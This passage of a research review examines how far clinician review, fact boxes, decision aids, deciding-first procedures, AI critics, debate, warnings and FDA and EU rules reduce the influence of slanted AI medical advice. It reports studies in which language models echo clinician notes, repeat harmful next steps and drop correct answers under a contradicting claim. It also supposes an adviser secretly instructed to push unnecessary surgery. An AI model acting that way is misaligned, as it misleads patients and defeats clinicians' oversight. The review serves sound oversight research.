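Physicians' doubt about their own answers could alone produce a large gap in switching between those who see the passage as supportive and those who don't. Suppose the citation has no effect, half of the physicians are unsure of their answer, and 70% of the unsure ones switch while none of the others do. If 80% of the unsure physicians and 20% of the sure ones see the passage as supportive, 56% of those who see support will switch, compared with 14% of those who don't. Chanda and colleagues told physicians to judge the passages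 separately from whether they believed the answer, which may have weakened the link between doubt and seeing support but can't have guaranteed its absence.

They acknowledge that their estimates of harm are observational and imprecise. The 95% interval around the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. They are less careful in the abstract, where they attribute the difference to the citations.

Some evidence suggests that citations increase acceptance. Chanda and colleagues mention an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in an AI's answers even when the citations were chosen at random. But the participants were not experts, and it is easier for people to say they trust an answer than to replace their own with it. It is plausible that citations also make doctors more likely to accept an AI's advice, but the size of any such effect is unknown.

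The experiment's design could make the problem look smaller or larger than it is in practice. The physicians had to judge every passage before they could answer, a step that a busy doctor might skip. The researchers also removed the names of guidelines and textbooks, which might otherwise have added authority. But they highlighted the sentences relevant to the topic, which may have made weak passages look more convincing.

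### When the AI is rarely wrong

Some of these trials planted far more errors than a good system makes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that was usually right. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart and in random order. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. Of the 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, 477 were wrong without the AI and right with it, and only 32 (0.6%) were right without it and wrong with it.

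This is good evidence against the idea that AI advice generally makes experts worse. It is weaker evidence about whether they can resist the AI's errors, because the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations. In 93 of those (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error.

Guo and colleagues describe this as pathologists adopting the wrong label, but in 81 of the 93 cases the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Many of these cases may have been hard for both people and software. The AI's agreement may still have discouraged pathologists from looking again, though the trial can't show how often.

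A fairer test considers only the pathologists who had been right on their own. In 12 observations, they gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's error. In 27 others, the final diagnosis was correct 26 times and wrong in some other way once. If the pathologists had been right without the AI in all 27, they adopted its error in 12 of 39 observations, or 31%, and the rate was higher if they had been wrong in some of them.

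In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had been right abandoned their answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%) when the AI was wrong. The two results are similar, but both rest on few cases. Pathologists also change their minds between readings without any wrong advice. Of the 32 diagnoses that got worse with the AI, 20 did not involve adopting its error.

The low overall rate of harm (0.6%) may not apply to slants. A diagnostic system makes errors only in some cases, but an adviser that habitually puts benefits before harms may do so in every plan it writes. For a slant like that, the 31% is more relevant than the overall rate because it comes closer to measuring how experts respond when a fault is present.

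Experts may also resist advice because they distrust machines. An article in Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject found this aversion, which was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

A low surviving share can mean that the reviewer is careful or only that she is hard to persuade. If the clinic's surgeon ignored half of all AI plans at random and followed the rest, a 20-point shift would fall to 10. The surviving share would be 50%, even though she had corrected no slants. Such distrust would also reduce the effect of good advice. In the skin disease experiment, physicians who had been wrong failed to adopt the AI's correct answer in 36% of cases.

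### Trials that changed the presentation

A few trials varied how professionals received AI advice. In the hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, clinicians followed a biased model's directives but not its flags. The clinicians made the final decision themselves, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy, a prompt shown to physicians alongside AI advice, but did not test the effect of slanted advice.

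*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two more studies. Umerenkov and colleagues found that physicians agreed with diagnoses more often when they came with an AI-written explanation, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. This suggests persuasive text can sway trained readers, but an explanation also adds information, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. Everett and colleagues found that AI advice improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. That comparison concerns when a doctor sees the AI's opinion, not the order of the facts within it.

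Roy and colleagues held the content constant more strictly, but they tested AI agents, not people. Four Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each then received a finding that contradicted the image, presented either as output from an image-analysis tool or as a statement by a radiologist. Claude Opus 5 had answered 13 questions correctly. It gave up one of those answers after the tool's output and ten after the radiologist's statement.

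The claims differed in how they were delivered as well as in the wording of their source. The models had to request the tool's output, which arrived as structured data, while the radiologist's statement appeared in the conversation without a request. The experiment was also a small pilot with models from one company. It still gives clinics a reason to be cautious about replacing the senior doctor with a second AI, because an AI reviewer that rejects a false claim in one form may accept it in another.

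### Rough estimates of the surviving share

We have no direct measurement of this, so the best guess depends on what the reviewer has besides the adviser's text. The table applies results from three kinds of experiment to a hypothetical 20-point shift.

| What the reviewer has | Source of the estimate | Surviving share | Shift after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the adviser's text | Swiss doctors and patients reading the same trial results | About 100% | About 20 points |
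| A draft to edit, with a false or missing fact | Doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues | 65–75% | 13–15 points |
| Her own answer, formed before she sees the advice | Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues | About 35% | About 7 points |

Only the top row is based on slanted wording, which moved the Swiss doctors about as much as the patients, though the true share could be lower. The estimate assumes that the reviewer decides from the slanted text as if she were the patient, and a reviewer who is looking for faults may be swayed less.

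In the middle row, we assume that a fault has its full effect on the patient if the doctor leaves it in the draft and no effect if she corrects it. The second assumption is optimistic if she corrects a missing risk by adding it in a subordinate clause at the end.

The bottom row assumes that the reviewer bases her own answer on the patient's notes, unaffected by the slant, and that she defers to a slanted plan as often as the physicians deferred to a wrong answer. Using the published interval, between 22% and 49% of the shift would remain, or 4 to 10 points of the original 20. The share could be lower, because a slant sways people less than a wrong answer does, or higher, because many treatment choices have no single correct answer for her to defend.

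The gap between the rows suggests that expert review can protect against a slant much more in some cases than in others. It doesn't prove that reviewers resist a slant better when they form their own view first, because the estimates come from different tasks. If the clinic's senior doctor sees only the adviser's two-paragraph summary, it is safer to assume that most of the shift remains.

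## Which formats and review procedures reduce the effect?

A clinic can change the text the AI adviser produces, or change how people read and check it. Hardly any trials test these remedies by comparing slanted and even-handed versions of the same plan. Most measure knowledge, accuracy or trust, so they can show that a remedy is promising but not how much of the slant's effect on decisions remains.

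### Both wordings, and numbers out of 100

If every plan states that 90 of 100 surgery patients survive five years and 10 die, the adviser can't influence the decision by choosing one wording over the other. The combined wording still affects how people judge a treatment, though. In the Swiss survey, doctors who saw every description of the new drug's benefit, including the relative reduction, called it more effective about as often as those who saw only the death figures, and much more often than those who saw only the survival figures.

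In 2002, Katrina Armstrong and colleagues gave about 450 people graphs of survival, of deaths or of both for a preventive operation. People who saw only deaths were less likely to want the operation than people in either of the other groups. A clinic that shows every patient both graphs presents the choice consistently, but it can't assume that decisions will fall halfway between those people make when they see only one.

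People can also misjudge risks when the denominators differ. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 of every 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. Giving every figure per 100 patients removes this problem for common outcomes, but a rare risk of 3 in 10,000 becomes 0.03 in 100, which is hard to picture. A plan that includes such a risk may need to give every figure per 10,000.

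A fact box applies these rules in a small table. For the clinic's two plans, it might look like this:

| Of every 100 patients | Surgery | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after five years | 90 | 85 |
| Dead within five years | 10 | 15 |
| Lasting nerve damage | 4 | 0 |
| **Burden on each patient** | Three months of recovery | Monthly blood tests for life |

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested fact boxes in two randomised trials, published in 2009. In one, people saw real advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with either the usual page of small print or a fact box. Asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of those with the box chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of those with the small print. The effect was large, but the choice was hypothetical. Small print is also a weak comparison, and the box gave clearer figures on benefits, so part of the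 gain came from better information.

A fact box limits emphasis by giving each outcome one line, but a table that omits the row for nerve damage looks as complete as one that includes it. The clinic can reduce this risk by choosing the rows for each type of decision in advance and having the adviser fill them in, because an empty cell is much easier to notice than a missing sentence.

### Patient decision aids

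A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options with their benefits and harms and helps patients work out which of these matter to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Most comparison groups received usual care, such as general information.

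| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 1.61 to 2.34 |
| Choice that matches the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | −3.05 to 0.59 |

If 40% of patients made a choice that matched their values under usual care, 70% would do so with a decision aid. This outcome is the most relevant to slanted advice, because patients who choose by their own values have less reason to follow the wording. However, the result comes from only 21 of the trials and is less certain than those for knowledge and risk.

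The review doesn't show that decision aids are free of presentation effects. The tamoxifen guide that Ubel and colleagues tested was a decision aid, and the order of its facts affected what women thought of the drug.

Decision aids seem to inform people without pushing them strongly in one direction. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* (2026), which pools earlier reviews, found that aids improved knowledge about cancer screening but had no significant effect on how many people were screened (odds ratio 0.87, interval 0.67 to 1.13). If 60% of people would attend screening without an aid, this ratio implies that 57% would attend with one, though the data are compatible with anything from 50% to 63%. The average effect could also be near zero because people changed their minds in both directions, as they should with a good aid if some of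 them had misunderstood the risks.

Decision aids add little time to consultations. Visits lasted 1.5 minutes longer when clinicians used an aid during the visit, and were not lengthened when patients read it beforehand. But patients may learn less by reading it beforehand. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* describes a trial of an aid about statins in which patients learned more when their clinician went through it during the visit than when a researcher gave it to them just before.

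*Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (2013) pointed out that the quality standards of the time required balance but barely explained what it meant or how to assess it. The group behind the international standards replaced them in 2026, after two rounds of voting by 202 people from 26 countries, including patients, researchers and policy makers (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026, *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*). The new version has seven criteria that define a decision aid, ten that the group considers essential for reducing biased decisions, and 54 that might improve quality. These criteria are agreed judgements informed by evidence, and agreement on them isn't evidence that an aid meeting all ten essential criteria produces unbiased choices.

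Published decision aids have also left out information. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, drew 20 aids at random from an approved international list and mapped each as a tree of possible choices and outcomes. Twelve had branches the text never discussed, and six had logically ambiguous phrasing. Many presented two options where more existed, sometimes by grouping several under "do not do this". For the clinic's patient, an aid that offered "surgery" or "no surgery" would group the lifelong drug with no treatment at all.

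### Random order and descriptive findings

Randomising the order of options removes a bias across patients but not within any one decision. In the earlier example of two equally good drugs, drug A's share was 54% or 46%, depending on which drug came first in the database. Shuffling the database before each query would bring A's share to 50%, but the choices of at least 8% of patients would still depend on the shuffle.

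Random order also does harm when one option is better. If 40% of patients take whichever of two drugs is listed first, all of them get the better drug when it is listed first, but half of them get the worse one when the order is random. Shuffling suits options that the clinic considers equivalent. For other options, the clinic can run the adviser on several input orders and combine the answers, which improved accuracy in tests by Lin, Seth and colleagues. The clinic can then present the options as a ranking and give the reason for it.

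Another option is to replace a directive with a descriptive finding. In the hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, descriptive flags from a biased model had no significant effect on decisions, though some participants may have ignored them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a doctor commits to an answer before reading the adviser's text, the text's wording can't have influenced that answer. She can then ask whether anything in the text justifies changing it.

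People who record their own answer before seeing an AI's advice may resist good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer.

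*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of consulting AI in a study of 70 American physicians using a customised version of GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted the case and their answer into the chat, read the AI's response and could then revise.

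Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group did 8.9% better (1.1 to 16). Before seeing the AI, the second group averaged 75% using ordinary reference material. Those physicians also had a second chance at each case, so the AI may not account for all of their improvement.

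These results don't show that reading the advice first is safer. The AI alone averaged 87%, so people who followed it more closely would tend to score higher, and Everett and colleagues planted no errors or slants in its advice. The trial therefore measures how much deciding first lowers scores when the adviser is good. Suppose deciding first lowers scores by 3 points when the advice is sound but raises them by 20 points when it is faulty. It would then raise the average score only if more than about 13% of the advice were faulty (3/23). A habitual slant could affect every plan, which favours deciding first, but it would probably do less harm per plan than a wrong diagnosis.

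### Prompts that force reflection

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In their experiment, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was right three-quarters of the time. Some had to answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to request it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

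People liked the most effective designs least, so a company that competes on user ratings has a reason to remove them. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. The research summary in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these designs can reduce over-reliance, as can highlighting uncertain phrases or withholding a direct answer, but that the effects vary between tasks and users.

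Extra time alone may not reduce the effect of wording. Philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study thought for longer when told to, but the framing effect stayed the same. Prompts that tell people what to think about have worked better. In a 2008 experiment by Almashat and colleagues with about 100 young adults, those who listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing showed no significant framing effect, while the rest did. In a study from 2000 by Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer, car experts valued a car after hearing someone else's figure. The figure influenced them much less if they first had to give reasons why it might be wrong.

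This suggests that the clinic could replace the instruction "please review carefully" with a specific task, such as restating the survival figure as deaths and writing down the best argument for the drug. The evidence comes from small experiments, and a doctor who does the task forty times a day might start pasting in the same sentence each time.

### A list of expected risks and a reviewer who sees only the facts

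A reader can list the risks she expects before opening the plan, then check whether the plan covers each one. The best automated omission detectors work the same way. In *Debiasing Omission Neglect* (2006), Frank Kardes and colleagues found that people formed more moderate opinions of a product described by only a few features if they first considered what they needed to know to judge it.

No trial seems to have tested such a list on AI-written plans. To catch an omission with it, a doctor must list the missing item and then notice that the plan leaves it out. If 70% of doctors list nerve damage and 90% of those notice that the plan omits it, 63% will catch the omission. A standard list written by specialists would be more likely to include the item, but doctors might compare it with the plan less carefully, because people can tick boxes without checking anything.

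Studies of surgical safety checklists have found very different effects. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals adopted a checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported a fall from 0.71% to 0.65% across 101 hospitals in Ontario, which could be due to chance. Both studies compared periods before and after the change, so something other than the checklist may explain some of the difference.

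A stronger procedure has one reviewer read the patient's notes and the trial figures, then decide without seeing the adviser's text or knowing what it recommended. Forensic scientists have good reason to work this way, because background information can change a trained judgement even when the physical evidence is identical. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had matched years earlier, but said that the prints came from a famous case of mistaken identity. Only one expert still called the pair a match. Five people are too few to show reliably how often this happens.

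The blind reviewer needs a source of facts other than the plan, or she will also miss anything the plan omits. The clinic also needs a rule for disagreements. If slanted wording shifts the first doctor's choices by 20 points and a coin toss settles disagreements with the blind reviewer, the final shift is 10 points, because the first doctor's choice prevails in half of the disagreements. If the blind reviewer always decides, the shift falls to zero, but the clinic gets no benefit from the adviser's text. Sending disagreements to a third person who reads both opinions would preserve some of that benefit but take more expert time.

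A variant that takes less work is to rewrite the plan before review. For their experiment, Cheng and colleagues had a model break an analysis into single claims written in a neutral style, and a clinic could do the same for its reviewers. This would remove slanted wording and some emphasis, but it couldn't restore missing facts.

### AI critics and debate

A second AI can look for faults that a human reviewer would miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who read these criticisms found about 50% more flaws, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

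In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges. This should help most with omissions. If an AI arguing for surgery leaves out the risk of nerve damage, the AI arguing for medication can strengthen its case by raising it. The method fails if neither AI can identify the risk, or if the judge is persuaded by style.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about long stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many judges already had strong opinions. Judgements were 4–10% more accurate after a debate than after a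 conversation with a single AI adviser.

All of these questions had correct answers, but a patient's choice between surgery and a lifelong drug may not have one. A debate could therefore supply missing facts without settling the decision. It could also add new presentation effects, since one side has to speak last and one side may write more persuasively.

Several AIs can work towards agreement instead of arguing opposite sides, but Bokov and colleagues cite work showing that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. They also cite a large comparison in which systems of AI agents were only moderately more accurate on clinical decisions than single models, but used more than ten times as much text and took over twice as long.

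### When the second opinion echoes the first

An AI reviewer is much less useful if it has seen the opinion it is supposed to check. Everett and colleagues noticed this in their trial, even though they had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer (the instruction is quoted in the 2025 preprint *From Tool to Teammate*). In a sample of 29 cases where the model had received that answer, its own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matched cases where it had not.

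Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models, with various reasoning settings, on 61 published cases. Each version analysed a case alone, then again after reading notes attributed to a clinician. With an expert's notes, the share of runs in which the AI and the clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For recommended next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The models also gave the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, but the expert's notes contained it, so they may only have copied it.

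When the notes omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting showed no drop. More reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen3 more resistant to the omission but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps, and clinicians had graded these by the worst harm each step could cause. Lopez and colleagues ran every case 20 times and tested a filter that kept only the steps a model repeated in more than half of its runs.

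| Possible harm | Harmful steps repeated, average run | Harmful steps left after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The filter requires many runs per case and would discard a good suggestion that the model makes only occasionally. In tests on three models, Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model the clinician was uncertain also recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes, while keeping the benefit of expert notes.

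Echoing a person's answer matters because people treat agreement as confirmation. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis is right 75% of the time and an AI's is right 85% of the time, their errors are independent, and they name the same wrong diagnosis in a fifth of the cases where both are wrong. If the AI never sees the doctor's answer, a diagnosis they agree on is right about 99% of the time. If the AI copies the doctor's answer in half of all cases, that figure falls to 84%.

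Deciding first therefore works best if the doctor doesn't share her answer with the AI until it has finished its own analysis. In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians pasted their answers in with the case. A second AI that checks the clinic's surgery plan should likewise produce its own plan from the patient's notes before it sees the original.

### Warnings

Warnings are easy to add, and many AI products already carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller messages work better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either that line or a set of cards describing the risks of language models, some specific to health and some with explanations of how the models work. Everyone then read the same five AI conversations about health.

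The cards reduced average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards reduced trust more than general ones. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without. Participants often wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but rarely said what they would check or how.

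The study measured trust, stated preferences and confidence, but not decisions, and participants didn't have to tell good advice from bad. A person who trusts all AI advice a little less may reject a sound plan as readily as a slanted one. The best evidence on choices comes from the e-book trial by Salvi and colleagues, in which most of the persuasive effect remained despite a warning and "Sponsored" labels. Naming the specific slant might help more, for instance by telling a patient that the plan has one line on nerve damage and ten on survival, but someone has to detect it first.

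### Legal rules

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes two of the conditions. The software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for them, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

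In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted the law to mean that only software offering a list of options could qualify. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics said this forced developers to invent alternatives when guidelines pointed to a single treatment. Invented alternatives are a poor safeguard because a useless option can act as a decoy, making another option look better.

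The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), says the agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA hasn't defined that phrase, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's reading of the law is unchanged. Ranked lists typically qualify as well, according to CITI Program, a provider of research training. A developer could therefore satisfy the rule on lists while putting the same drug first every time.

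Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could cover an AI adviser with secret instructions to push unnecessary surgery, but probably not one that merely tends to list benefits before harms.

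Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it specifically mentions automation bias. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output and to disregard or override it, but the article doesn't prescribe a format for the advice or an order in which to read it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.
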